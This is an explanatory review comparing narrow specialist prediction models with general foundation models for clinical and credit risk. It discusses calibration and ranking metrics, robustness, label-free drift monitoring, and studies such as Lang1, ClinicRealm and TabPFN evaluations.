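# Narrow specialist models and general foundation models in high-stakes prediction

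## Specialist and general models, and how their predictions are judged

Hospitals use statistical models to predict which patients will deteriorate, banks use them to predict which borrowers will default, and grid operators use them to predict how much electricity a region will need tomorrow. The traditional tool is a specialist model, which a developer builds or trains to predict one outcome, or a few related ones, from one kind of data. The newer alternative is a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data, a step called pretraining, and users then apply to many tasks, with or without further training.

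A hospital that wants early warning of which patients will need intensive care can train a specialist model on its own past admissions, using vital signs, laboratory results and a label recording what happened to each patient. Or it can give the same records to a general model that it already runs for other purposes. Both kinds are common in American hospitals. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology-policy office, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict the course or risks of inpatients. A survey covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* found that 31.5% of non-federal acute-care hospitals had generative AI built into their patient-record systems that same year. A bank assessing loan applications faces the same choice, but it may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers defaulted.

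### Three senses of "narrow"

People who recommend narrow tools may have any of three properties in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

A model has narrow training data if its developer trained it only on examples of its task, such as one bank's past loans. It has a narrow architecture if it is designed around the structure of one kind of problem. For example, convolutional networks, long the standard for medical images, apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so a lesion produces much the same response wherever it appears. A model has a narrow permitted use if a law, licence or hospital policy restricts what people may use it for.

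Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, are the usual specialist method for tables. They add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The algorithm would work on rainfall as readily as on loans, so a trained model's narrowness comes almost entirely from its data. If a hospital restricts a chatbot to scoring sepsis risk, the chatbot is narrow only in its permitted use.

The EU AI Act treats a system's intended use separately from a model's capability. *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that this concept poorly fits products such as ChatGPT, which have no single aim. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by the European Commission, is based on "significant generality" and competence across many distinct tasks, however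 the provider markets the model. Selling a general model for one job therefore does not make it narrow. Anyone writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to specify whether the argument relies on narrow use or narrow capability.

### The kinds of general model

A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model trained mainly on text. A user writes out a patient's record in words and numbers and asks for a risk, and the model generates its answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o producing 0.1875 as four tokens ("0", ".", "187" and "5"). This procedure does not ensure that the number matches an observed rate. Typed decision models, a variant that appeared in 2026, are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers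 instead of generating text.

A domain foundation model is pretrained on one field's data, such as patient records or retinal photographs. It typically converts each case into a list of numbers, which a small classifier fitted to labelled cases uses to estimate the risk. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN has no language component. Its developers pretrain it on a very large number of synthetic tables. Given a new table's labelled rows and an unlabelled row, it predicts the missing label without retraining. Similarly, a time-series foundation model takes past measurements and predicts the values likely to follow.

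Users can apply these models zero-shot, with no training on labelled examples of the task. They can also use in-context learning, which supplies labelled examples with the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on such examples.

### Why either side might win

No learning method can be best on every possible problem. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) uses this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, to explain why designers build assumptions into specialist architectures. If the assumptions fit the task, the specialist needs less data to find the pattern. It also learns from local labels, which reflect facts that no textbook contains, such as how one hospital codes its diagnoses or whom one bank turns away before they apply.

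A general model starts with knowledge from outside the prediction task. The text used to train an LLM already links high blood lactate to sepsis, so the model can make some use of a lactate reading without any labelled patient data. This knowledge should help most when labels are few, and tests support this.

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested seven language models on rows from ten datasets in October 2026. The best, GPT-6 Luna, scored 62.5 on macro-F1 when given a row and a description of its columns. Macro-F1 is a classification score out of 100 that weights every class equally. Gradient-boosted trees trained on all the available labels scored 80.0. With about 64 or more labelled rows, the tabular model TabPFN-3.5 and methods trained on those rows matched or beat every language model given the same rows as examples. In spotting anomalous records,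 however, the decision model Kev-27B slightly outperformed the best of five trained detectors. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, so these figures are not an upper limit for language models in general.

A hospital with thousands of admissions a year can easily supply 64 rows. For rare outcomes, though, the requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because if 2% of patients fall ill, 64 rows will contain only one or two cases to learn from.

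### Ranking and probability

Suppose a model gives case $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The most common measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and a tie counts as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

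AUROC depends only on the order of the cases. Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves: among all cases given a probability of 20%, one in five should have the outcome. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the cases into $B$ groups by predicted probability, takes the gap in each group between the mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and the observed rate $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases $n_b$ out of the total $N$:

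$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, and it responds to both ranking and calibration. Lower is better.

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

An invented example with five patients shows how far ranking and probability can part. Model B's figures are simply Model A's divided by ten.

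| Patient | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | well | 60% | 6% |
| 3 | ill | 40% | 4% |
| 4 | well | 15% | 1.5% |
| 5 | well | 5% | 0.5% |

Both models rank five of the six ill–well pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. But Model A's probabilities add up to two expected illnesses, which matches the actual number, while Model B's add up to 0.2. Model A's Brier score is 0.157. Model B's is 0.354, which is worse than the 0.24 from giving every patient a 40% risk. If doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%, they act on four patients with Model A, including both who are ill, and on none with Model B.

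A weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the cases are grouped. In the same table, Model A's ECE is zero if all five patients are in one group, but 0.08 if they are split into the top three and the bottom two. Two published ECE figures are therefore comparable only if the analysts grouped the cases in the same way.

Real models can also rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a specialist model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women from outside its training data. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. The researchers corrected most of this error by fitting a simple curve that converts the old probabilities to new ones. This correction requires local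 labels and cannot improve the ranking, because it keeps the cases in the same order. If those labels are available, a model that ranks well but is badly calibrated is therefore easier to fix than a well-calibrated one that ranks badly.

### How many alarms are right

A warning system turns probabilities into alarms, and for rare events most alarms are false even when the model is good. Take 10,000 patients of whom 2%, or 200, are ill. Let the model have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the well. It raises 160 true alarms. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 well patients, which makes 980 false ones. Of 1,140 alarms, 14% are right. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

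$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

In a unit where 20% of patients are ill, the same model's positive predictive value (PPV) rises to 67%.

The 2% is realistic for general wards, where Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put the rate of deterioration at about 0.02 per patient-day. They compared two illustrative scores. The first had an AUROC of 0.93, but at a sensitivity of 85% its PPV was only 11%, and it produced 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second had a lower AUROC, 0.88, but at a sensitivity of 70% its PPV was 30%, with six calls a day. Many wards would prefer the second score. A deployed specialist model also had a low PPV. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model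 in a paediatric intensive care unit that predicted 73% of 99 critical events between one and 24 hours ahead, but only 12% of the admissions it flagged went on to have one.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that AUROC is the wrong measure for warning scores. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that it misleads when events are rare, because it is meant to measure ranking, and the burden of false alarms is a separate matter. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since neither would choose a model on AUROC alone.

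### Does low confidence mark the errors?

Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how well staff can predict where each will go wrong. This failure predictability depends on three things that a hospital or bank can test, starting with the model's confidence. If errors are concentrated in low-confidence cases, a clinician can review those and accept the model's other predictions.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify its errors. The appropriate measure is a second AUROC, computed on the model's correct and wrong answers. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

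In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as general agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps with tools, and rated their confidence after each task. The study measured the calibration of these ratings and how well they separated successes from failures. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Separation improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The models were completing tasks rather than estimating risks, but the results show that calibration can improve without an improvement in separation, which is the more useful property.

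When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 3% risk of deteriorating, about three in every hundred of them will deteriorate. Each of these cases looks like a confident error, but only a group of cases can show that the model failed.

### Do answers stay stable when the input is reworded?

A random forest, another specialist method built from decision trees, takes in only the numbers in fixed columns, so renaming a column cannot affect it. An LLM also takes in the column names. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, on artificial data with a simple linear pattern, changing variable names like "X0" to names like "First_Variable" shifted its average error by as much as 82%. Reordering or rounding the data shifted TabPFN's error by 0.2% to 3%, and a random forest's by at most 0.15%.

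Newer language models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each table without altering its content, for instance by shuffling the columns or turning a row into sentences. Between 32% and 43% of each model's row classifications changed under at least one rewrite. The changes fell on borderline cases and roughly cancelled out, so most of them did not show up in overall accuracy, even though an individual applicant's loan decision could depend on the column order.

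Clinical text causes similar problems. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared triage advice on cases before and after a change of style, using only cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict both times. On one triage question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the case was written in an uncertain tone. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that, under a clinically worded prompt, adding irrelevant variables clearly affected the stability of hospitalisation risk scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the weakness varies between models, a buyer has to test the exact model on offer.

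Stable decisions can also be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the decision models' confidence predicted which row classifications would flip (AUROC 0.82 to 0.87) much better than which were wrong (0.59 to 0.74). On row classification and anomaly detection, 17% to 23% of decisions were wrong but stable, and the models were almost as confident in these as in the correct ones. Asking the question five different ways would not reveal any of these errors. Confidence can also be only weakly related to stability. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.2 between the two in the extraction of data from clinical notes.

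### Can anyone detect a harmful shift without labels?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The surest way to find out whether a shift has made a model less accurate is to compare its predictions with outcomes, but those are only known later. Users of a model that predicts 14-day mortality must wait two weeks, and users of a model that predicts loan default must wait far longer.

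In the meantime, staff can monitor the model's inputs. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, and that the shift may come from a real change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline. For example, an influx of older patients and a laboratory's switch to different units can both change an average, but they require different fixes.

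Some shifts that harm a model's predictions don't change its inputs. If a recession makes borrowers with the same incomes and debts more likely to default, their applications look the same as before. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes requires labels, and that estimating the loss of performance requires either labels or additional assumptions.

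*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that partly solves this problem under suitable assumptions. The network's last layer represents a range of plausible decision rules instead of a single one. On familiar data, the monitor draws many rules from that range and records how much the most deviant one disagrees with the main prediction. In deployment, it repeats the calculation on each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds nearly all the recorded values.

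On tumour slides from unfamiliar hospitals, D3M detected the deterioration 89% of the time from ten samples and 99% from fifty. On a small heart-disease dataset, it detected deterioration 69% of the time from fifty samples, with wide variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on models that predict 14-day mortality from hospital records. A model trained on admissions before 2018 continued to perform well in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the drop. D3M needs a network that its operator can train by gradient descent, so in this form it doesn't work with gradient-boosted trees or with an LLM that a hospital can reach only through a vendor's interface.

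## Hospital outcomes predicted from clinical notes

Doctors and nurses record details in clinical notes that are missing from a hospital's tables, such as how frail a patient looks or whether anyone at home can help. LLMs can read this text directly, so notes should suit general models better than most other hospital data does. But two studies from spring 2026 reached opposite conclusions. At NYU Langone Health in New York, a small model trained on the hospital's own notes beat every general LLM tested. On public records from a Boston hospital, general LLMs beat small models fine-tuned for the task.

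### A model built from one hospital's notes

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained Lang1, a family of domain foundation models, on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. The main version, Lang1-1B, has 1 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model from January 2025. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Lang1 on labelled notes, each formatted as a multiple-choice question, and used the probability it gave to each option as its risk estimate.

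They tested it on five tasks built from 668,331 notes. One task uses the discharge note to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The other four use the admission note to predict death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic disease, and whether an insurer will refuse to pay. All the test notes date from 2024, later than any of the training data. Both this study and the Boston one report AUROC as a percentage, so 50% is no better than guessing.

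| Model | Use | Mean AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | fine-tuned | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | fine-tuned | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 671B | zero-shot | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | fine-tuned | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | zero-shot | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

Fine-tuning on local labels accounts for much of the spread in scores. It put the 70-billion-parameter model, a general LLM, eight points ahead of DeepSeek R1, which is about ten times larger. Pretraining on clinical notes also mattered, since Lang1-1B beat Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of the same size with the same fine-tuning, by almost 13 points. Lang1's lead over the 70B model is harder to interpret. To save memory, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model by training only a small set of added parameters, and full fine-tuning might have narrowed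 the gap.

GPT-4o's score probably understates how well it predicts. Jiang and colleagues had no access to its internal probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the "yes" answers, which allows only eleven possible scores per patient. About 2% of the patients died in hospital. If a model answers "yes" 1% of the time for one patient and 5% of the time for another, more often than not neither will get a "yes" in ten tries, and the two patients will tie when AUROC is calculated. This may be why GPT-4o got no higher than 69.8% on any task, while DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2% on mortality.

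That mortality result is the exception to the general pattern, because R1 scored only 1.7 points below Lang1-1B without needing any labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death in a note closely resemble those in published case reports, which are plentiful on the web. Published text contains much less about which claims New York insurers refuse.

### Whether pretraining alone teaches prediction

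Jiang and colleagues also tested Lang1 zero-shot at intervals during its pretraining. Its reading-comprehension scores rose as it processed more text, but its AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed close to 50% or below throughout, even though half of its pretraining data was clinical text. General instruction tuning made no difference, so the question format alone did not explain the poor results.

A likely reason is that a discharge note rarely records what happened to the patient a month later. A model trained to predict the next word of a note therefore gets little practice at predicting readmission. Labels connect each note to its outcome. When the researchers fixed the total number of training tokens, performance rose with the share that came from labelled examples.

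Pretraining on clinical notes still helped Lang1 make better use of those labels. With up to 362,259 labelled discharge notes, a pretrained Lang1 beat one that started from random parameters by 4.7 points. With only 100 labelled notes, the pretrained model beat a Llama model of the same size by 17.9 points, although the Llama model had extra training on published biomedical text rather than clinical notes.

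For the versions of Lang1 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the evidence supports the paper's claim that clinical prediction "does not emerge from pretraining alone". The claim is too strong as a general rule, because DeepSeek R1 also had no labels from NYU, yet scored above chance on every task.

Lang1 also transferred well to another hospital. When fine-tuned on NYU's readmission data and tested on patients in Boston, it scored only 1.2 points lower than when fine-tuned on Boston data. It was well calibrated on all five NYU tasks. Pretraining Lang1-1B took about 30 days on 64 H100 chips and cost roughly $180,000, which is affordable for a large hospital system but probably not for a small one.

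### General models on public records

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 LLMs with five BERT-style models and 11 methods for structured records. BERT-style models, which follow a 2018 design, are small language models that convert text into numbers for a classifier. Most of the data came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public, de-identified databases of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

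The most realistic test used notes from a patient's first 24 hours to predict death in hospital. DeepSeek R1 scored 90.75% and GPT-5 89.75%, both zero-shot. The best BERT-style model, GatorTron, scored 87.97% after fine-tuning, although its pretraining data had included MIMIC-III notes. Only 20 of the 200 patients in the test set died, so a lead of 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the LLMs matched a fine-tuned clinical model without training on any labels than that they "decisively outperform" BERT-style models on notes, as Zhu and colleagues write.

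A second mortality test used the summaries doctors write at the end of a stay. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 97.9%. GatorTron scored 91.5% in an earlier version of *ClinicRealm* (2024), whose updated tables come from runs in April 2025. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the summaries, but they acknowledge that text written after the outcome still reveals it. The test therefore measures how well a model recognises a death that has already happened.

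Specialist models with enough labels outperformed general models on structured records, which here were tables of vital signs and laboratory results. AdaCare, a neural network designed for repeated hospital measurements, reached 94.3% for mortality on MIMIC-IV after training on 8,750 patients, while GPT-4o reached 86.0%. GPT-4o scored higher only when Zhu and colleagues cut the training set to ten patients, five of them positive cases, which lowered AdaCare's score to 80.0%. Even then, GPT-4o needed example cases in its prompt to outperform AdaCare, and scored 76.2% without them.

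Scores varied widely among specialist models. In the earlier version's tables, the gradient-boosted model CatBoost scored 71.2% on the same mortality task with all 8,750 patients, while neural networks that process measurements in sequence scored 92% to 94%. A hospital that had tried only CatBoost would have concluded that GPT-4o was better than a specialist model. But on a smaller set of COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China, CatBoost scored 99.4% with ten training examples, and GPT-4o scored at most 96.8%.

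Combining discharge summaries with structured records didn't help the LLMs. GPT-5 scored 97.6% on mortality from the summaries alone, 81.3% from the records alone, and 92.0% from both. The pattern was the same for readmission. A hospital therefore can't assume that giving an LLM more of the patient's chart will improve its predictions.

### What clinicians found in the reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also had the LLMs explain their predictions, and five clinicians rated the explanations' accuracy and safety from 1 to 5. They reviewed 100 cases, 25 for each combination of outcome and data type. For predictions made from discharge summaries, the explanations averaged 4.30 for mortality and 2.80 for readmission. The clinicians could see the true outcome as they rated, which may have made them harsher on wrong predictions.

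In 28% of the false alarms, at least one clinician found that the model had cited a fact that the record contradicted or did not contain, such as a disease the patient didn't have. No clinician found such an error in the correct predictions. If that holds in larger samples, checking the cited facts would be a practical way to catch some false alarms, about 17 of the 60 here. The paper also concludes that missed cases come from flawed logic, but it has almost no evidence for this because the sample contained only one missed case.

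The models also raised many false alarms. In the review's 100 cases, they flagged 60 of the 84 patients who did not have the outcome, and only 15 of their 75 alarms were correct. The same models ranked patients well, with the highest AUROCs in several of the comparisons, but many of their risk estimates were evidently too high for the cut-off in use.

### Why the two studies disagree

The specialist models had very different amounts of training data. For readmission, Jiang and colleagues could fine-tune on up to 362,259 labelled notes, about 41 times the 8,750 available to GatorTron. Zhu and colleagues also gave GatorTron and every other fine-tuned language model at most 512 tokens of text per case, or roughly 400 words, but allowed the prompted LLMs 8,192. The 512-token limit applied even to Clinical-Longformer, which is designed to take 4,096.

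Lang1 had the same 512-token limit, and at NYU the zero-shot models did no better with full-length notes. The limit probably hurt performance more on MIMIC-III, where the input joins all physician and nursing notes from the first day in chronological order, so 512 tokens may cover only the first few hours.

NYUTron, a BERT-style model with 109 million parameters that NYU researchers introduced in 2023, scored only slightly lower than Lang1 on average across the same five tasks, so the BERT design itself is not the weakness. Pretraining for both NYUTron and GatorTron included notes from the hospital where each was tested, so NYUTron's clearest advantage was a much larger set of local labels. *ClinicRealm* therefore shows that LLMs can match or beat a specialist trained on several thousand patients and parts of their notes, but not that they would beat Lang1.

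Prior exposure to the Boston data may also help explain the LLMs' success on it, since MIMIC-III has been available since 2016 and developers seldom disclose what they train on. But DeepSeek R1 must have some real ability to predict death from text, because it scored 94.2% on NYU's mortality task and cannot have memorised NYU's private notes. It scored lower on MIMIC-III, at 90.75%, but the patients differ too much for a close comparison, as about 2% died at NYU and 10% in the MIMIC-III test set.

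General models have also improved. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that clinical models with 345 million parameters substantially outperformed every general model that relied on in-context learning. By 2025, zero-shot LLMs had caught up with GatorTron, a clinical model of the same size. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from August 2025, while the general models that Jiang and colleagues name are older. Neither study includes a model from 2026. A newer LLM might well close the small gap on mortality at NYU, but it is less clear that it could do so on insurance denials, where the useful facts are local and mostly unpublished.

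### The readmission results

The two studies seem to differ most on readmission, although both use discharge notes to predict it within 30 days. In the table, the NYU scores are limits taken from each model's range of scores across tasks, and the MIMIC-IV scores come from the April 2025 runs.

| | NYU Langone | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the outcome | about 11% | 26.5% (53 of 200) |
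| Death soon after discharge counts as readmission | no | yes |
| Fine-tuned specialist | Lang1-1B, at least 76.7% | GatorTron, 76.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, zero-shot | 60.4–71.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | at most 69.8% | 75.9% |

The specialist beat DeepSeek R1 by a clear margin on both datasets. The apparent conflict comes from other models' high scores on MIMIC-IV: 87.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, 87.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 86.3% for GPT-5. Gemma 3, a general model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 85.2%, 27 points more than R1. General ability can't explain why Gemma 3 beat R1, because R1 is a much stronger model.

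The researchers' definition of readmission may explain it. All 200 test patients have a readmission label, including 17 who died in hospital. Zhu and colleagues count a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If their rule also covers patients who died during their stay, these 17 make up about a third of the 53 positive cases. Their summaries describe the death, so a model that treats death as the outcome will rank all 17 at the top, while a model that predicts only future events may give them no chance of returning and rank them at the bottom.

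Suppose two models are equally good on the other patients, with an AUROC of 0.82. Every positive case has the same weight in AUROC, so the two treatments of the 17 deaths give:

$$\frac{17}{53}+\frac{36}{53}\times 0.82\approx 0.88\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{36}{53}\times 0.82\approx 0.56$$

These are close to the actual scores of DeepSeek-V3 (87.3%) and DeepSeek R1 (58.2%). The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV as the alarm threshold falls, mostly reflects the patients at the top of the ranking. R1 scored 56% on it and GatorTron 59%, even though R1's AUROC was 18 points lower than GatorTron's. This is also what one would expect if R1 ranked most patients sensibly but put one group of positive cases at the very bottom.

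Zhu and colleagues do not report this explanation, and only the individual predictions could confirm it. If it is correct, part of the LLMs' lead over GatorTron also comes from recognising deaths. Discharge summaries usually state the patient's final condition near the end, and GatorTron, which reads only 512 tokens, would seldom get that far. The explanation would also make the clinicians' low ratings for the reasoning on this task less surprising.

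The NYU result is the better guide to predicting readmission. It comes from a far larger dataset, uses test data from a later period than the training data, and does not count deaths as readmissions. Jiang and colleagues also excluded rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative-care notes to limit the task to acute readmissions. On that task, a model trained on local labels clearly beat the general models of 2024 and early 2025.

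### Medical tools that answer questions

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone. Oermann also co-wrote the Lang1 study, whose results favour specialist models. The two papers are compatible because the newer one tested how well models answer medical questions rather than how well they predict hospital outcomes.

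In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that researchers compared two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 questions from two public benchmarks, and that a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. OpenEvidence is an LLM trained on medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference. Both answer questions from across medicine. They are narrow in subject and intended use, but neither is a specialist model for predicting an outcome.

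EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. OpenAI created HealthBench, which is a reason to discount GPT's lead on it, but not Gemini's or Claude's.

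The journal's peer reviewers objected that general models may have trained on the benchmarks' published answers, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians, drawn from a pool of 12, rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and the general models again scored higher. Spichak quotes two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and the physician Adam Rodman, who considered this test the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi also pointed out that such ratings favour general models because these models write more fluently.

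OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, citing "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the authors had sought access to its system for a competing product and published the paper after being refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce, and the researchers had indeed released only some of the 100 questions. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who rated the answers.

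Specialising a model may still help, even if the *Nature Medicine* result is right. A medical tool may do worse than a general model only because it is built on an older or smaller model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, which also found that several general LLMs beat most medical ones, notes that such systems differ in age and scale of training as well as in specialisation.

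The result is also weak evidence of how well a model predicts patient outcomes. An exam question already has an answer, usually in published text, and a rater can compare a response with existing medical knowledge, but no one knows at discharge whether a particular patient will be back within 30 days. Risk estimates also have to be calibrated, which neither benchmark tests. Jiang and colleagues found that several models from the MedQA leaderboard did poorly on NYU's hospital tasks. They also found that Lang1 got steadily better at answering science questions during pretraining while its predictions about patients stayed no better than chance.

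## Risk estimates from structured patient records

Much of a hospital record is diagnosis codes, laboratory values and vital signs rather than prose. On this kind of data, *ClinicRealm* found that specialist models trained on enough labeled data ranked patients by risk better than LLMs did. But a doctor who reads "12% risk of death" also needs that figure to be accurate, and few studies of general models have checked whether it is. The reliability of these estimates depends a good deal on the kind of general model used.

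### Tabular foundation models

Among foundation models, the case for using tabular ones on structured patient records is strongest, because they are pretrained to predict labels in tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that TabPFN beat all previous methods "by a wide margin" on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

TabPFN has done less well on clinical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve yes-or-no outcomes, such as five-year survival with colorectal cancer. The datasets held between 788 and 139,528 patients, though the researchers cut the largest to 100,000 to fit TabPFN's limit. TabPFN beat the best of the twelve methods on two tasks and lost to it on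 ten, but most of the differences were within 0.02 AUROC. TabPFN typically took 5.5 times as long, even though it ran on a data-centre graphics chip and the others ran on ordinary processors.

TabPFN lost on ten of the twelve tasks, but that count overstates its disadvantage. The researchers chose the best established method after scoring all of them on the test patients, which gave the established methods twelve chances to benefit from luck and TabPFN only one. They also resampled only the training data, so their confidence intervals don't account for chance differences in which patients were in the test set. Still, some form of gradient boosting won eleven of the twelve tasks, so a hospital that had chosen boosted trees in advance would probably have lost little. Shaktah and colleagues interpret the results as near-parity, which is the fair reading.

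Other comparisons also show no consistent winner. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (2026) ranked both TabPFN and CatBoost in the top tier across eight hospital datasets. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* (2026), which used emergency and critical-care data, found that XGBoost was often the strongest or most stable method, though the foundation models were catching up. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on public diabetes data (0.842 against 0.828) and heart-disease data (0.901 against 0.885). It scored lower on two intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

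### Whether their probabilities are right

Shaktah and colleagues measured ranking and running time but not calibration. Calibration is hard to measure precisely on real patients, because nobody knows a patient's true risk, only whether the patient died. Ebrahim (2026) avoided this problem in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* by generating artificial patients from known formulas, so that every prediction could be compared with the true risk. The study compared three current models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression, a version of the standard statistical method that stays stable when events are few.

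TabPFN-3.5 was about as far from the true risks as the regression in 44 of 48 scenarios, and closer in the other four. Those four all had 200 patients and a 3% event rate, so there were only about six events to learn from. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 set-ups at random, many with more predictors. The foundation models were clearly closer to the true risks in 25% to 38% of these and clearly further away in none, a better result than the paper's title suggests.

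Neither regression nor the foundation models were reliably well calibrated, though. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, only 63% to 83% of training samples produced a regression, TabPFN-3.5 or Mitra-v2 model that met Ebrahim's calibration standard. At a 3% event rate, only 35% to 50% did. A hospital has only one training sample and can't tell from the training data alone whether it will produce a well-calibrated model.

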